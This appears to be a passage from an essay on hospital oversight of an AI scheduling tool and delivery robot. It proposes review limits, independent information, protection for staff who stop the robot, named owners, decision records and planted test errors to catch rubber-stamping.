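These findings suggest practical conditions for any step that the hospital gives to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a useful standard for research teams that work with AI, under which human approval is more than a formality only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and override or escalate a recommendation.

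The person needs enough time to do this. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 alerts would take years to clear at about 50 reviews a week, the rate Anthropic has reported. The hospital should therefore limit how many questions the tool may ask in a night. It should also choose what the robot does while it waits for an answer. If the robot carries on until somebody objects, a busy nurse will in effect approve everything. If it waits by the lift and a porter collects anything urgent, the nurse can finish with a patient before answering.

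She also needs information that has not passed through the tool. The experiment with clinicians choosing antidepressants suggests that a tool's own explanations are a poor substitute. Committee members could read patients' complaints in full as well as the tool's summary, and occasionally spend a night on the ward. For large decisions, somebody could list options before seeing the tool's.

Protection from reprisal matters because a stop's drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. A go-around uses fuel and delays passengers, but no record shows the accident it may have prevented. Similarly, a nurse who stops the robot will have late linen recorded against her, but nobody will count the hours that patients slept. The European protection for people who oversee couriers' software does not cover her, so the hospital could promise not to discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith, and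 leave names out when it reviews the night's stops. The promise may not be enough if her manager is still judged on delivery times, so the hospital should also exclude nights with stops from those targets.

Each step should have a named owner, with a deputy for nights and holidays. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that having two official overseers created a risk that neither would take responsibility. The table cells that name two parties, such as management and the union, carry the same risk, so somebody has to be responsible for calling the meeting. Each owner also needs the time and power to act, because otherwise they would only be a scapegoat.

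The owner should record the reasons for each decision, including the options she rejected and whether she followed the tool's recommendation. A ward manager can't judge whether it is time to restore the robot if nobody wrote down why it was suspended. The record also helps reveal rubber-stamping. If the committee has accepted the tool's first choice all fifty times, the hospital should check whether the tool is very good or the committee has stopped thinking about its recommendations.

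The hospital could plant mistakes to test whether committee members read the evidence and notice a missing option before they choose. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often they spot them. The hospital could occasionally give its committee a proposal with a false delivery figure, or a list of options that leaves out the porters, and reveal the error before anyone acts on it. People probably do better when they suspect a test, so the results would somewhat overstate the committee's usual performance. Such tests also can't show whether the committee gives sleep the right weight, because there is no agreed answer to compare its judgment with.
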